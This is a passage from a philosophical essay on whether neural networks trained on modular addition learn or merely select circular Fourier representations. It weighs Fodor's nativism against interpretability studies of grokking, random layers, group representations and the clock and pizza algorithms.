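When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, it learned almost half of the training pairs but did no better on pairs left out of training than guessing, which would give 0.5 per cent accuracy. The random layers therefore carried information about which pair had come in, but not in a form that let training recover the sum. The kernel-regime argument predicts much the same for fixed random features. The result counts strongly against the idea that the untrained network already uses the representation, or even computes the sum for a later layer to use.

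In the last row, by contrast, the network reached perfect accuracy with trained embeddings, a trained output layer and random layers in between. Zhong and Andreas infer that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", and that training only has to find the right way to encode the inputs and outputs.

But the encoding is a large part of the algorithm. When Zhong and Andreas plotted the trained embeddings, the numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. So the trained embedding layer contains the circular order, and with it the cosine and sine of each number. The other trained layer converts the result into scores for the 199 candidates. The random layers only have to combine the two input numbers, which means producing the products of sines and cosines in the angle-addition identities. They can plausibly do this without special preparation, because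 almost any nonlinear function, like squaring, yields such products. These roles are inferred from which layers changed, since Zhong and Andreas did not trace the individual products through the random layers.

Transformers with random middle layers do not succeed at addition simply by storing the answers in their trained layers. On a task with arbitrary answers, such transformers of width 128 memorized only 4.5 per cent of the examples, while fully trained ones memorized 80.5 per cent. Since random layers are poor at helping a network store facts, the success on addition must come from computation in the random layers.

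The computation is also spread across many neurons. In the first random layer, the ten most active neurons accounted for only 3.3 per cent of the variation in activity, while ten well-chosen directions, each a weighted mixture of all the neurons, accounted for 63.6 per cent. In what Zhong and Andreas call "subspace selection", the trained embeddings steer the activity into a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful. This differs from selecting a lottery ticket, which involves deleting connections.

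The random layers do not appear to be specific to addition. Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings and output layers around random middle layers for three other tasks: looking up an item in a list, adding ten-digit decimal numbers and checking whether parentheses balance. Accuracy was 100 per cent on all three. Relabelling the numbers gives more exact evidence. If a network has learned addition modulo 199, shuffling the rows of its trained embedding and output layers in the same way makes it compute a relabelled table just as accurately, with the same random layers. Whatever those layers contribute, they contribute equally to every relabelled table, and the order of the numbers is entirely in the trained parts.

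Width also matters. At width 16, training only the embeddings and output layer gave 1.3 per cent accuracy, while training the whole network gave 97.2 per cent. A network that narrow therefore needs its middle layers trained too. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully training a wide network refines the mechanism its random layers already provide or builds a different one.

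## Whether the training data teach the representation or only trigger it

Random initial weights favour no order of the numbers, so the order on a trained network's circles has to come from the training pairs. The pairs could teach the order or only trigger it. In Fodor's terms, experience that teaches a concept is evidence about what it applies to, whereas experience that triggers one is only a cause. Laurence and Margolis give the example of high doses of vitamins, which might conceivably leave a person with a new concept even though the vitamins have nothing to do with what the concept is about. Ordinary experience can look like a trigger too. Laurence and Margolis quote the linguist Noam Chomsky, who observes that children grasp a word after very few presentations, perhaps only one, and all arrive at much the same meaning. Chomsky concludes that the child already had the concept available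 and mainly learns a label for it.

We can therefore test whether the data teach by changing what they support and seeing whether the learner acquires something different. If the experimenter in Fodor's example had called the red cards "flurg", the subject would have ended up sorting by red, but a different vitamin would not have produced a concept that matched the vitamin.

Passing the test is necessary for learning but not sufficient. Rule and Piantadosi's word processor has a button for every chapter of *The Hobbit*, and different buttons produce different text, but all the text was already in the machine. Unlike the effect of pressing a button, the effect of evidence also depends on how much there is and how reliable it is. Researchers have trained networks like those that learn modular addition while varying the operation, the number of examples and the share of correct answers.

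### Other operations

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. When three or more elements are combined, it doesn't matter which neighboring pair is combined first. One element changes nothing, and every element can be undone by an element of the set. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, in which combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on which element comes first. For example, swapping the first two of three objects ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

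Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so they cannot represent a table like this one, but matrices can. A representation of a group, in the narrower mathematical sense, assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller independent assignments. For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representations are the rotations at the 56 frequencies, plus the trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. $S_5$ has six nontrivial ones. The simplest, "sign", assigns 1 to a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another, "standard", is easiest to picture for four objects placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, where every reordering is a rotation or reflection of the solid. Five objects need the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, so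 the matrices are 4-by-4.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks learn other groups by a general version of the rotation method. The network encodes $a$ and $b$ as matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the correct answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The trace of a rotation through an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$, so for modular addition the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the familiar formula apart from the factor of 2.

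In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on $S_5$, nearly all of the embeddings' variance lay in the 17 of 120 dimensions that belong to the sign and standard representations. A random embedding would have about 14 per cent of its variance there. When they removed these two representations from the final scores, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.6. Giving every answer equal probability would produce a loss of 4.8. Keeping only these two representations lowered the loss by 70 per cent from its original value.

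Two of the seven groups they trained networks on have 118 elements. One is addition modulo 118, and the other is the set of rotations and reflections of a regular 59-sided polygon. Both tasks present the elements as arbitrary codes, so the random initial weights cannot favour one group's multiplication table over the other's. After training, each network's embeddings consisted almost entirely of irreducible representations of the group it was trained on. In the two-layer networks, these accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The difference in what the networks learned must therefore come from the examples.

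#### Matrices or blocks of permutations

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion about the mechanism. Two reorderings, applied one after the other, move the object in place 1 to place 5 exactly when the first moves it to the place from which the second moves an object to place 5.

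A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. In an idealized example from Stander and colleagues, one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place, and the other contributes the same values with the opposite sign, so the total is zero only if the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the combined reordering without using matrices. The 24 reorderings that send place 1 to a given place form a coset, which is why this is called a "coset circuit".

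Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening in 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if the output depends only on whether the contributions sum to zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which, unlike the ReLU, is zero only when the total is zero, cut the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign case, and showed that neurons tuned to cosets would produce most of the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

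The dispute is a reason for caution about inferring a mechanism from the patterns in a network's weights. It makes little difference to the test, however, because cosets depend on the table just as irreducible representations do. It also doesn't carry over directly to addition modulo 113. That group has a prime number of elements, so the only smaller group inside it contains just zero, and it has no useful cosets of this kind.

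### More and fewer examples

Nanda and colleagues had speculated that weight decay favours the Fourier solution because memorizing gets more expensive as the training set grows. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea into a theory with testable predictions. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large scores from a smaller parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Let $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ be the norm that a memorizing circuit needs for $D$ training pairs, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the constant norm that an adding circuit needs. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two are equal:

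$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}.$$

With more pairs than this, weight decay favours the adding circuit. If the network also learns to memorize faster than it learns to add, it groks. (Liu and colleagues' theory has a critical amount of data too, but theirs marks the point at which the pairs determine the arrangement of the embeddings, whatever it costs in weights.)

Varma and colleagues separately measured how large the weights had to be for memorizing and for adding, using transformers with $p = 113$. As the training set grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks whose scores consisted almost entirely of the right waves did not. However, the weight size needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some adding networks for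 the same scores.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a network should lose the ability to add if most of its training examples are removed. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the complete table and then continued training on a small part of it. When the part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero while accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at nearly the same number of training pairs for different strengths of weight decay. The theory also predicts this consistency, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion.

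Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much advantage. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling accuracy. One other run, with 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million epochs before it learned to add perfectly. The critical size also depends on what the network has already learned. A new network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70 per cent accuracy, whereas one that could already add kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

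Chomsky's child needs perhaps one example, while these networks need many hundreds and still depend on them after they have learned to add. A trigger would no longer be needed once the representation existed. But ungrokking does not fit learning well either. A person who can add does not lose the ability when she is given fewer sums, and the answers left in the new training set were all correct, so it contained no evidence against addition.

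A list may be the best account of a few facts, but at 800 pairs it is no longer the shorter description. Writing out 800 answers takes about 5,500 bits, nine times the 599 needed to specify a circular order that fits the table. Even with an allowance for the layers that use the circle, a learner that preferred the shortest description would probably keep the circle. This would be true even if the small set counted as all the network's evidence, on the grounds that the network has no record of earlier pairs except its weights. The networks respond to the number of examples, but the size of the weights determines the outcome, and weight size is only a rough measure of evidential support.

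The theory also depends on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

### Wrong answers

Training examples can also be wrong, and a learner should then give more weight to examples that agree with one another. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues replaced a share of the training answers with random ones and trained two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. A network without weight decay, trained on half the table with 35 per cent of those answers wrong, reproduced almost 100 per cent of the training answers, including the wrong ones, and answered almost 100 per cent of the unseen pairs correctly.

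To tell which neurons did which job, Doshi and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were in a single frequency, using the same ratio of fourth powers to squares that He and colleagues used to track sparsity. The neurons fell into two clusters, one periodic and one not. When the researchers deleted neurons starting with the least periodic, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers in the training data, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Starting with the most periodic had the opposite effect.

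With suitable weight decay, almost all the neurons became periodic, and the network's accuracy on its training set settled near 65 per cent because it now gave the true sums for the pairs labelled with wrong answers. It had fitted all the training answers earlier in the run and dropped the false ones only after it generalized. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalization left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output. With too little data or too many wrong answers, networks memorized everything and did no better than chance on unseen pairs.

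The clean division between neurons may occur only in networks that square their input. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. The networks' accuracy on unseen pairs was sometimes poor, but keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Sorting whole neurons into generalizing and memorizing ones worked less well, which suggests that many neurons do some of both. Swaroop had also recovered an accurate adder from ReLU networks with wrong training labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models which had memorized false answers to addition problems still computed the correct results in their hidden layers and overrode them later.

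A network can find the rule even when four answers in five are false, but these false answers do not support any rival rule. They are spread evenly over 112 possibilities, so a rule such as $x + y + 1$ fits only about 0.7 per cent of the training pairs, while true addition fits 20 per cent. These experiments used only random errors, so they don't show how a network would divide its weights between two rules that both have substantial support. A harder test would make the false answers agree with one another, for instance by giving $x + y + 1$ for a third of the pairs.

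### What the examples leave open

A nativist can accept all these results and still point out how little the examples determine. Nanda and colleagues' training set omitted 8,938 pairs, and there are more than $10^{18{,}000}$ ways to assign answers to them. The architecture and the preference for small weights must determine which of these the network learns.

But all learning from examples depends on such preferences. The cards that Fodor's subject saw also fit the rule "green until Thursday and blue afterwards". Laurence and Margolis compare Fodor's puzzle to Nelson Goodman's riddle about such cases. If a learner's prior preferences turned evidence into a mere trigger, nobody would have learned anything, and Fodor's subject would not have learned which cards are flurg. What matters is how specific the preferences are. A preference for small weights isn't specific to circles, and it leads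 to other features when the network is trained on other tables.

These networks don't learn all tables equally well, though. The rule $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ determines every answer just as addition does, yet Power and colleagues' networks only memorized the answers they were trained on. Examples can teach a network only the regularities that its architecture and training method allow it to learn, and group structure seems to be among them.

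Another objection is that Fodor counted only hypothesis testing as learning, and gradient descent involves no explicit hypotheses. On his definition, even fine sensitivity to evidence is not enough for learning, just as nobody says that a photographic plate learns because it varies with the scene in front of it.

The order in which networks fit their examples gives this objection some support. Liu and Lu found that networks fitted the false answers slightly faster than the true ones at the start of training, which would be unlikely if the networks were weighing credibility. Liu and Lu suggest that each false answer can change the weights more than a true one does.

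But a photographic plate records only the scene in front of it, errors included. The networks generalize to pairs that were not in their training data, and under weight decay they end up contradicting the training examples that don't fit the rule. That is close to treating the examples as evidence, even if no step in the process resembles reasoning. If the nativist insists that learning requires explicit hypotheses, then Fodor's two categories, hypothesis testing and triggering, probably don't cover this process.

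### Can selection pass the test?

Even if the examples work as evidence, training does not necessarily construct the representation. In Fodor's model, learning is selection. The subject already has the concepts GREEN and CIRCLE, and the cards determine which one she keeps.

Networks may work in a similar way. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of modular addition to every finite group. It proves that each neuron that squares its input almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation of the group in the training table. In the paper's equations, training increases an energy for each neuron that has a separate term for each nontrivial irreducible representation. A term is large when the neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights fit together as the group requires.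 The table determines the terms, one of which comes to dominate depending on the random initial weights.

In their experiments on reorderings of four objects, the initial weights influenced which representations the neurons ended up with. Representations with smaller matrices can reach a higher energy, but more neurons ended up with larger-matrix representations, because random initial weights usually have more of their total size in those. The theorem assumes training on the complete table and an approximation that holds while the scores are small, so it doesn't show how much data the process needs.

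If training selects features already latent in the random initial weights, He and colleagues would get different features from the same weights by changing the operation table, so selection is consistent with the test on operations. It is also consistent with Doshi and colleagues' results, because weight decay could remove the memorizing neurons and leave periodic ones that grew from waves in the initial weights. The three kinds of experiment are much stronger evidence against mere triggering than against selection.

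Even if training selects the circular order from a stock of all possible orders, the examples have to supply practically everything that distinguishes it from the others. A nativist might say that the random network has a button for each table and that the pairs press one of them. There are about $2 \times 10^{182}$ relabelled versions of addition modulo 113, so specifying one button takes about 606 bits. That is enough to specify the whole table once we know that it is a relabelled version of addition. The buttons in Rule and Piantadosi's word processor save the typist work because there are only nineteen of them. If there were a button for every possible book, finding the right one would be as much work as typing the text.

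The choice of frequencies is different, because the complete table contains no evidence for using frequency 14 rather than 15. Varma and colleagues remark that a network typically uses the frequencies that were strongest in its initial weights, which agrees with what Ding and colleagues found. The particular sample of training pairs may also affect the choice, but only as a cause, not as evidence. "Triggering" is therefore a fair description of how the data affect which frequencies the network uses.

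## Whether the acquired features are primitive, and whether networks acquire the same ones

Even if training gives a network a representation that it lacked, a nativist can reply that the network only assembled it from parts it already had. Fodor's argument is about primitive concepts, which have no such parts, so a counterexample would have to be a network that learns something primitive.

### Stored positions and computed sums

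The trained network stores the position of each number but calculates the position of each sum. For example, the one-hot code for 5 selects one row from a table of 113, and that row holds values close to $\cos(5w)$ and $\sin(5w)$ for each key frequency $w$. The network reads these values directly from the table, without moving one step from 4 or applying a cosine to an earlier representation of 5. Changing the row for 5 leaves the other 112 rows unchanged.

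The network calculates $\cos(w(a+b))$ from the stored positions of $a$ and $b$, using the same weights for every pair. If we change the stored position of 5, the network's representation of every sum that involves 5 changes too. So if "primitive" means not composed of other representations, the stored positions are primitive and the representations of sums are not. This argument is based on how the algorithm works and is not taken from the works cited.

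One objection is that a position also has parts, namely its coordinates. Modulo 7, the number 5 was at (−0.22, −0.97), so one could say that the network composes the number's position from those two values, as a definition composes "bachelor" from "unmarried" and "man".

Unlike "unmarried" and "man", which each mean something on their own, the two coordinates depend on where we draw the axes. Turning the axes by 30 degrees changes both values but not the circle. The network has no preferred axes either. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons sharing a frequency have different phases, which amounts to projecting the same circle onto different directions. In one training set-up, about 5 per cent of the embedding weights also lay outside the range from −1 to 1, so they could not be entries of a rotation matrix. McCracken and colleagues conclude that the embedding holds scaled projections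 of rotations, not the rotation matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described.

Even if coordinates count as parts, they too are stored values, so the objection only moves the primitives down one level, to the coordinates. Rule and Piantadosi also point out that the parts of a concept need not be concepts.

The objection works better against the whole embedding, which places each number on several circles at once. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) shows how separable these circles can be in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another and updates an internal state each time. Rangamani trained one on 30 per cent of the table for $p = 113$, and it used six frequencies. Accuracy stayed at 99.4 per cent or higher when any one of them was removed from the output layer, but fell to 87.3 per cent with three removed, 28.3 per cent with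 four, and chance with all six. The full code for 5 is therefore a compound of several positions, and only its position on a single circle is a candidate for a primitive.

A harder problem is that a position on the circle means little by itself. The network can use the position of 5 only because the other numbers have matching positions and later layers can read them. A nativist who thinks a primitive must have its content independently of other representations could deny that the position is primitive. On that view, the smallest thing the network acquires is the whole circle.

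### What a position represents

The position of 5 might represent the symbol's place in a cycle or a rotation that the network applies to the other number, or it might just be a convenient code.

The acquired feature probably does not represent the number five, since nothing in the table of sums distinguishes numbers from the hours on a 113-hour clock. Its content can at most be structural. The cycle also need not follow the order of counting. On the circle of frequency 14, each step moves eight places in the usual order, so the neighbours of 5 are 13 and 110.

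The cycle matters more than the shape or frequency of the waves. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* holds for any nonzero frequencies, and Swaroop proves a similar result for square waves. Cosines at frequency 14 and square waves at frequency 35 are different codes, but both place every symbol in a cycle that fits the table.

"Place in a cycle" seems a fair description of what the positions represent, since later layers rely on distances round the circle. The scores that Nanda and colleagues fitted closely follow a pattern in which wrong answers score lower the farther they are round the circle from the correct one. There would be no reason for this pattern if the positions were arbitrary labels and the cycle existed only in our description of the network.

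It is harder to choose between a place and a rotation, because both descriptions predict the same answers. We can describe 5 + 4 as combining two places, or as turning the point for 5 through the angle for 4.

An intervention can distinguish between the descriptions only if they predict different results. Turning the first number's position by one step on every circle should increase the answer by one in any accurate network with circular embeddings, because it moves each number to its neighbour's stored position. A turn of half a step is more informative, because no number is stored at the resulting position. The distortions that Fuentes and colleagues found between the stored points are some evidence for 113 separate places rather than rotation through arbitrary angles.

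*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) describes a more general limit on such experiments. A table with separate scores for every pair and a single shared rule can make identical predictions, but the table allows $p^2(p-1)$ independent changes to those predictions, while the rule allows $p-1$. When $p = 7$, these counts are 294 and 6. Lžičař found both counts in the same trained network, 294 when any of its weights could change and 6 when keeping only the changes that treat all pairs alike. Networks with random weights gave the same counts.

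The counts therefore depended on which changes the experimenter allowed, not on what training had built. An intervention can test a stated hypothesis about a mechanism, but it can't rule out every other description.

Knowing the mechanism a network uses may not be enough to determine what its features represent either. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-ten addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Since the model adds the same way for "six months after August" and "five days after Wednesday", what its internal states represent in these cases depends on more than how it adds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* also warns that when researchers speak of "the" feature for something, they are often referring to several internal representations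 with slightly different contents and roughly the same role.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with the same circles can also use them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures. The "clock" is the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies coordinates to add the angles. The "pizza" averages the two points instead:

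$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

and likewise for the sines. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$.

Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the numbers 5 and 4 sit at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. Their average is at 231.4 degrees, 0.90 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of the answer, 2. The pair 1 and 1 also sums to 2, and its average is at 51.4 degrees, opposite the first. Doubling that angle also gives 102.9 degrees. For each sum, the averages of all the pairs lie on one line, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

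To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ does most of the work. The scores for a candidate $c$ are then

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the pizza's weakness. For 6 + 3 it is only 0.22, because the two points are nearly opposite and their average is close to the centre, where the slices meet. (The squaring networks of He and colleagues have the square of this factor in their scores, so they resemble pizzas more than clocks.)

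Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the procedures apart. One compares how a small change to each embedding affects a score. If a network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, the same change to either one has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The similarity of the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 for a typical pizza and 0.33 for a typical clock.

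The other measure compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. For a single circle isolated in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

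The pizza network also needed more circles. Its three main circles gave the correct answer for 91.4 per cent of pairs, while the clock network's three gave it for all of them. The pizza network had three further circles at twice the frequencies of the main ones, so points nearly opposite each other on a main circle lie close together on the corresponding further circle. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles grew from lottery tickets in the random initial weights and that training formed the others to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses. They did not test the conjecture, but if it is right, one network would contain both selected and constructed circles.

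Which procedure a network learns depends largely on its attention. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in varying proportions. Networks tended to learn the pizza procedure when their attention was mostly uniform and the clock procedure when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock procedure, perhaps because extra width makes the other layers more capable. Some networks seemed to combine the two procedures.

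Both procedures need circles because, on a circle, pairs with the same sum have angles that add up to the same total and averages that lie on the same line. The network can therefore recover the sum with a simple operation, either multiplication or averaging.

Even so, only about a third of the accurate one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones met the strict test for circular embeddings. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues argue that these shapes are mostly an effect of plotting, since plotting one frequency's wave against another's does not give a circle.

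### One procedure or several?

McCracken and colleagues think clocks and pizzas use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by. On their account, each frequency instead narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

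They tested the account on networks with one to four hidden layers. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed waves in $a+b$ as well as separate waves in $a$ and $b$. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it, as the exact theorem would suggest.

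This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common. But McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a sinusoidal response fits their definition, so the theorem adds little to the finding that neurons respond sinusoidally. They compare their abstract algorithm to a standard search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two programs can follow the same method and still compute its steps differently, as the clock and pizza algorithms do.

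Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction between pizza and clock networks. They examined the combined inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In the networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had published, these inputs formed almost the same filled disc, which is the shape that averaging produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead formed a torus, which keeps the two positions separate. The disc is a projection of this torus.

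Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice", but their appendices suggest a weaker conclusion. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carried a wave in $a+b$. The first of Zhong and colleagues' two measures still differed between the architectures on average, though the values for individual networks overlapped.

The final scores give another reason for doubt. In an ideal pizza, the clock formula can explain at most $8/\pi^2$, or about 81 per cent, of the variance in these scores, because the formula lacks the factor that depends on $a-b$. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, it explained 95 per cent. That network may well begin by averaging, but its output is closer to a clock's than to an ideal pizza's.

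Rangamani's recurrent network also appears to use the clock algorithm. Waves in $a+b$ fitted its final state with relative errors of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent, although Rangamani normalized the state first, which could have hidden some dependence on $a-b$. Other training runs used six to eight frequencies.

The dispute is not settled. No independent group appears to have tested the reply by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, and *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) still lists angle addition, the pizza and the approximate Chinese remainder theorem as separate algorithms. The evidence seems to favour a continuum between clocks and pizzas, with architecture and training settings determining where a network falls.

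### Counting by weights, algorithm or content

Whether training produced a new representation depends on when two representations count as the same. The trained networks fall into different groups under each of the three obvious standards.

| Counted by | Networks with different frequencies | Clock and pizza networks | New after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different | Different | Yes, but partly inherited |
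| Algorithm | Same, if the procedure is the same | Different, or the same on McCracken and colleagues' broader description | Yes, except perhaps for one step |
| Content | Same | Same | Yes for a place in the cycle, no for the symbol's identity |

Counting by weights needs care, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that ignores such differences. It works for networks that multiply signals instead of using functions such as ReLU, and it gives a perfect score only when one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's for every input. The paper compares copies of one network from throughout its training on modular addition. The network kept changing after its accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped, and its frequencies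 settled only near the end.

If the standard is this fine, training produces new representations all the time, even while a network memorizes. Selectionists also have their strongest case under this standard, because the random initial weights influence which frequencies the trained pattern contains.

If networks that use the same algorithm count as having the same representation, the five transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied all acquired the same one, even though their frequencies differed. That representation was new, because an untrained network carries out neither procedure. The step that combines two positions may be an exception, since the wide random layers that Zhong and Andreas tested could do it without being trained themselves.

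If we count features by their content, differences in frequency and procedure don't matter, but we have to say what the content is. If the embedding of 5 represents only which symbol came in, the one-hot code already represented that, and training changed only the format, which a nativist may prefer to say. But the symbol's identity alone does not help the network with pairs it has never seen. For those it needs the symbol's place in the cycle, which the initial embeddings do not represent.

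The best evidence for selection concerns weights, not the content that Fodor's argument is about. If a network's random weights favoured frequency 14 over 15, that helps to explain why it ended up with one circle and not another. It does not show that the network could already represent a place in the cycle, because either frequency would have given it the same content.
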